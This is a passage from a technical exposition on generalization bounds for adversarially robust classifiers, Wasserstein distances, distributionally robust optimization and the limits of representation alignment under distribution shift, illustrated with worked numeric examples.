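The second term has a factor of ½ because the extra part of the score can help fit the noise only when the sum of the noise signs falls on one side of zero. Their statement leaves out a term for b, which adds at most β/√n if b can take any value between −β and β.

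Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, show that under ∞-norm attacks the adversarial complexity is never smaller than the ordinary one, and that it must grow with the input dimension d unless the weights have a bounded 1-norm. This agrees with the previous result, because for these attacks M_q is a limit on the 1-norm. If we limit only the 2-norm, the 1-norm can be √d times as large.

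The same calculation works for other norms. If the weights have a bounded p-norm, the extra term grows as d^(1/q − 1/p) when q is smaller than p and doesn't depend on d otherwise. Attacks in the 2-norm therefore add no dimension dependence when the weights have a bounded 2-norm. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) describes precisely when the extra term appears for perturbations in any norm of this family.

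The dependence on dimension matters less than it seems for images, because R also grows with the number of pixels. On CIFAR-10, with M₂ = 1 and ε = 8/255, the second term is at most 0.87/√n, compared with 28/√n for the first.

A deep network has no simple formula for the worst perturbation. Khim and Loh let the attacker choose a separate perturbation for every path from the input to the output, which can only raise the loss. For a network with D hidden layers, the complexity is then at most

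A (F₁R + q₁ε) · (√(2D ln 2) + 1) / √n

where F₁ is the Frobenius norm of the first layer, q₁ is the largest dual norm of any of its rows, and A is the product of the ∞-norms of the later layers. The attacker again adds only a few percent on CIFAR-10, but A can be enormous. The ∞-norm of a layer with 1,024 inputs is its largest row sum, ignoring signs, and can be 32 times its spectral norm. With several classes, the bound also acquires a factor proportional to their number. Yin and colleagues find a dimension dependence for neural networks as well, and suggest limiting the 1-norms of the weight matrices.

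If every network in the class has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, there is a simpler route. An attack can lower the margin of a single-score classifier by at most Lε, so it can succeed only on inputs with a margin of Lε or less. Shifting the ramp loss by Lε gives

error rate under attack ≤ share of training inputs with margin ≤ γ + Lε, plus the same two terms as before

The shift doesn't change the slope of the ramp, so the attacker doesn't affect the complexity term. Only the first term increases, because fewer training inputs have such large margins.

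None of these bounds explains the wide gap that Prach and Lampert measured between certified accuracy on training images and on test images. A bound with a complexity term in the thousands allows a gap of any size.

### A representation shared by several tasks

A team with little data for its own task can use a representation learned on other tasks. *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning* (Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-stage method for this. First, adversarial training on t source tasks, with n labeled examples each, produces one shared encoder and a head for each task. The team then freezes the encoder and adversarially trains a new head on m examples of the target task.

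Their result for Lipschitz losses concerns the excess risk, which is the target task's adversarial risk minus that of the best encoder and head in the permitted classes. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the terms for how closely the tasks are related, it shrinks as

√( d·c(head)/n + d·c(encoder)/(nt) ) + √( k·c(head)/m )

where d is the number of input values, k is the length of the representation, and c measures the complexity of each class without an attack. The encoder is the expensive part to learn, and its term is divided by all nt source examples. The target examples pay only for the head, and there the attack costs a factor that depends on k instead of d, because the frozen encoder turns every input perturbation into a perturbation of the representation.

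In the proof, Watkins and colleagues replace each input with a finite set of perturbed copies, chosen so that everything the attacker can reach is close to one of them. The number of copies grows exponentially with d, but the complexity depends on the logarithm of that number, so the attack multiplies the complexity by about √d · log d. The Lipschitz constants of the loss, head and encoder determine how close together the copies must be, so they affect this factor only through logarithms. These constants can still make the complexity large even without an attack.

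The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded, that heads and encoders are Lipschitz, and that perturbed inputs stay within the permitted range. It also assumes that the tasks are diverse enough for an encoder that is near-optimal on the source tasks to be near-optimal on the target. For smooth losses, such as the squared error on a bounded range, a faster rate holds, with 1/n in place of 1/√n, when some permitted predictor has zero adversarial risk.

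A predictor with small excess risk can still be fragile if the best permitted predictor is fragile. The theorem also requires all the tasks to have the same input distribution, so only the labels may differ. It therefore doesn't cover cases like Nern and colleagues' ImageNet encoder, which was far more sensitive on Fashion-MNIST.

### Shift as a transport cost

To allow for different inputs, we need a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the least average distance over which we must move the examples of one distribution to turn them into the other:

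W₁(P, Q) = min over plans of E‖x − x′‖

A plan (or coupling) pairs each x from P with an x′ from Q so that the x values still follow P and the x′ values still follow Q. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) compares this to turning one pile of dirt into another with the least work.

Suppose labels travel with their inputs, so that a plan may pair a dog only with another dog. For any such plan,

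R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x′), y) − ℓ(f(x), y) ] ≤ C · Lip(f) · E‖x′ − x‖

where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant of the scores. This is the per-input inequality, averaged over the plan. It holds for every plan, including the cheapest, and we can swap P and Q, so

|R_Q(f) − R_P(f)| ≤ C · Lip(f) · W₁(P, Q)

For example, let each picture be a single number, with dogs at 1 and 3 and ostriches at −1 and −3, all equally common. The score is f(x) = x, positive for "dog", and the loss is logistic, so C · Lip(f) = 1. A new camera moves every picture one unit to the left. The transport plan with the smallest average distance moves each picture by 1, so the bound on the change in risk is 1. The risk rises from 0.181 to 0.241. The dogs' average loss more than doubles, but the ostriches' average loss falls, and the bound does not account for this cancellation.

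If the share of dogs changes, no transport plan can preserve the labels, so the distance is infinite. We can bound the effect of this change separately. If the loss never exceeds M, going from 50% dogs to 60% changes the risk by at most 0.1M.

A second formula for the distance, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, uses Lipschitz functions instead of plans:

W₁(P, Q) = max over 1-Lipschitz φ of E_P[φ(x)] − E_Q[φ(x)]

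In the camera example, φ(x) = x reaches the maximum of 1. The theorem implies that W₁ is the best possible distance for this purpose if we know only the loss's Lipschitz constant, because some function with that constant changes by the full amount.

It also gives another bound for unseen data. The training set is itself a distribution, so the risk of every predictor f differs from its average training loss by at most C · Lip(f) times the distance between the training set and the true distribution. However, Kuhn and colleagues point out that this distance shrinks only as n^(−1/d) in d dimensions. With Prach and Lampert's estimate of 28 dimensions for CIFAR-10, halving the distance would take about 270 million (2^28) times as many images, while halving the complexity term for a linear head takes only four times as many.

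The distance also combines with certified radii. If the average movement is D, at most a fraction D/r of the inputs can move by r or more, so

error rate after the shift ≤ share of original inputs without a correct prediction certified at r + D/r

The largest LipNeXt certifies 81.7% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 36/255. For a shift that moves images by 0.01 on average in the 2-norm, the model's error rate is at most 18.3% + 7.1%, or about 25%. Realistic shifts are much larger. Random noise of about one brightness step in every pixel value moves an image by 0.22, so the bound exceeds 100%.

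### The worst distribution within a given distance

Often nobody knows what the new distribution will be. Distributionally robust optimization looks for the decision that does best under the worst distribution in some set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock to order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. A common modern choice is a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution within a distance ε of the training set. Applying the bound on risk to each of them gives

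worst risk in the ball ≤ average training loss + ε · Lip(ℓ∘f)

where Lip(ℓ∘f) is the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the input, which is at most C · Lip(f). Training with a penalty on this constant therefore limits the worst risk in the ball.

According to the 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues, the two sides of the bound are equal if the loss is a convex function of the input and examples may move anywhere in the space. Logistic regression meets both conditions. Its worst-case risk is exactly the training loss plus ε times the dual norm of the weights, so a familiar penalty on large weights also protects against shift. If we measure movement in the ∞-norm, the penalty is the 1-norm of the weights.

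A linear head with cross-entropy also meets the conditions if representations may move anywhere. The constant is then the largest distance between two rows of the head, provided that the training data include at least one of the two corresponding classes. Lin and Sun found the same constant. For a deep network, the loss is not convex in the input, and the right-hand side is usually only an upper bound.

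*Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (Chu, Lin and Toh, 2024) replaces convexity with a weaker condition. From every training point there must be another point, at least ε away, toward which the loss rises at an average rate arbitrarily close to the Lipschitz constant. The worst distribution then moves a small fraction ε/D of the examples to such a point at distance D. The average distance moved is ε, and the risk rises by nearly ε times the constant.

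In an extreme example from the 2019 tutorial, all the data are at 0, the loss is max(0, x − 1) and ε = 0.5. Moving every point to 0.5 leaves the loss unchanged. Moving 1% of the data to 50 is the same average distance, but it raises the risk to 0.49. Moving a smaller fraction proportionally farther brings the risk arbitrarily close to the limit of 0.5 without reaching it.

Now suppose inputs cannot exceed 2, just as pixel values have a maximum. The worst shift then moves a quarter of the data to 2, which gives a risk of 0.25, half the bound. Chu and colleagues recover this value by measuring the loss's slopes only from the training points. The steepest line from 0 to any permitted point has a slope of ½, and using ½ as the constant makes the bound exact.

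Losses with an upper limit, such as the ramp loss, also break the equality when ε is large, because the risk can't keep rising.

### Moving a few inputs far or every input a little

Adversarial risk corresponds to a stricter kind of ball, in which no single example may move by more than ε. The Wasserstein-1 ball limits only the average movement. It contains every distribution an attacker with budget ε could produce from the training set, and many others. In the camera example, before the shift, the two balls give very different results for the hinge loss and ε = 0.5:

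| Permitted change | Worst hinge risk | Worst error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Every input moves by at most 0.5 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Inputs move by 0.5 on average | 0.5 | 50% |

An attacker can't push any picture across the boundary at 0. In the Wasserstein ball, the pictures at 1 and −1 can each move by 1 while the others stay still. This puts half the data on the boundary, where they are errors if ties count as errors.

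Khim and Loh explain the difference for linear classifiers. Under attack, the hinge risk rises by at most ε‖θ‖_q times the share of training inputs whose hinge loss is positive after the attack. The Wasserstein penalty is ε‖θ‖_q regardless of that share. If a good robust classifier exists, the share is small, so training against the Wasserstein ball is needlessly cautious for someone who cares only about attacks. Such training is better suited to rare but drastic changes, such as a few cameras failing completely.

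### When the labels no longer match

All the bounds for shift assume that each input keeps its label when it moves. In practice, a team usually has unlabeled pictures from the new source and can measure only how far the inputs have moved. Suppose the dogs and ostriches in the camera example swap places. The distribution of inputs stays the same, so the distance between the old and new inputs is 0, but the risk rises from 0.18 to 2.18. When the distance accounts for labels, it is 4 and the bound still holds, but the team can't compute this distance without labels for the new pictures.

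This matters for a popular way of adapting to new data, which trains the encoder until the representations of old and new inputs have the same distribution. Zhao and colleagues (2019) give an example in which this alignment ruins an easy classification problem. In the old data, x is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and pictures with x above −½ are dogs. In the new data, x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and pictures with x below 3/2 are dogs. All other pictures are ostriches. The rule "dog if x is between −½ and 3/2" classifies every picture correctly.

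If the encoder maps each old input x to x + 1 and each new input x to x − 1, both sets of representations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they align perfectly. But a representation of 0.7 is labeled "dog" in the old data and "ostrich" in the new. The labels differ this way at every representation, so a head that is right on the old data is wrong on the new, and its two error rates add up to 100%. Limiting the encoder's Lipschitz constant wouldn't prevent this, because an encoder with a constant of 1 can produce these representations by sloping down for inputs between 0 and 1.

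When the representations match exactly, the difference in risk comes entirely from the labels. If the loss lies between 0 and M, the difference is at most M times the average gap between the old and new label probabilities for the same representation. In the example, this gap is 1 everywhere, but alignment can't detect it because it measures only the representations.

A change in the class proportions is enough to cause errors. Suppose 50% of the old pictures and 90% of the new ones show dogs. If the representations of the two sets are perfectly aligned, any head predicts "dog" equally often on both. It must then get the share of dogs wrong in at least one set, and its two error rates add up to at least 40%.

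Watkins and colleagues cite work showing that robustness to small perturbations is neither necessary nor sufficient for a classifier to transfer to a new domain. Labeled data from the new domain can be used to estimate the error rate there directly. With 1,000 labeled pictures that weren't used in training, Hoeffding's inequality puts the estimate within about four percentage points of the true error rate at 95% confidence, whatever the classifier's Lipschitz constant.
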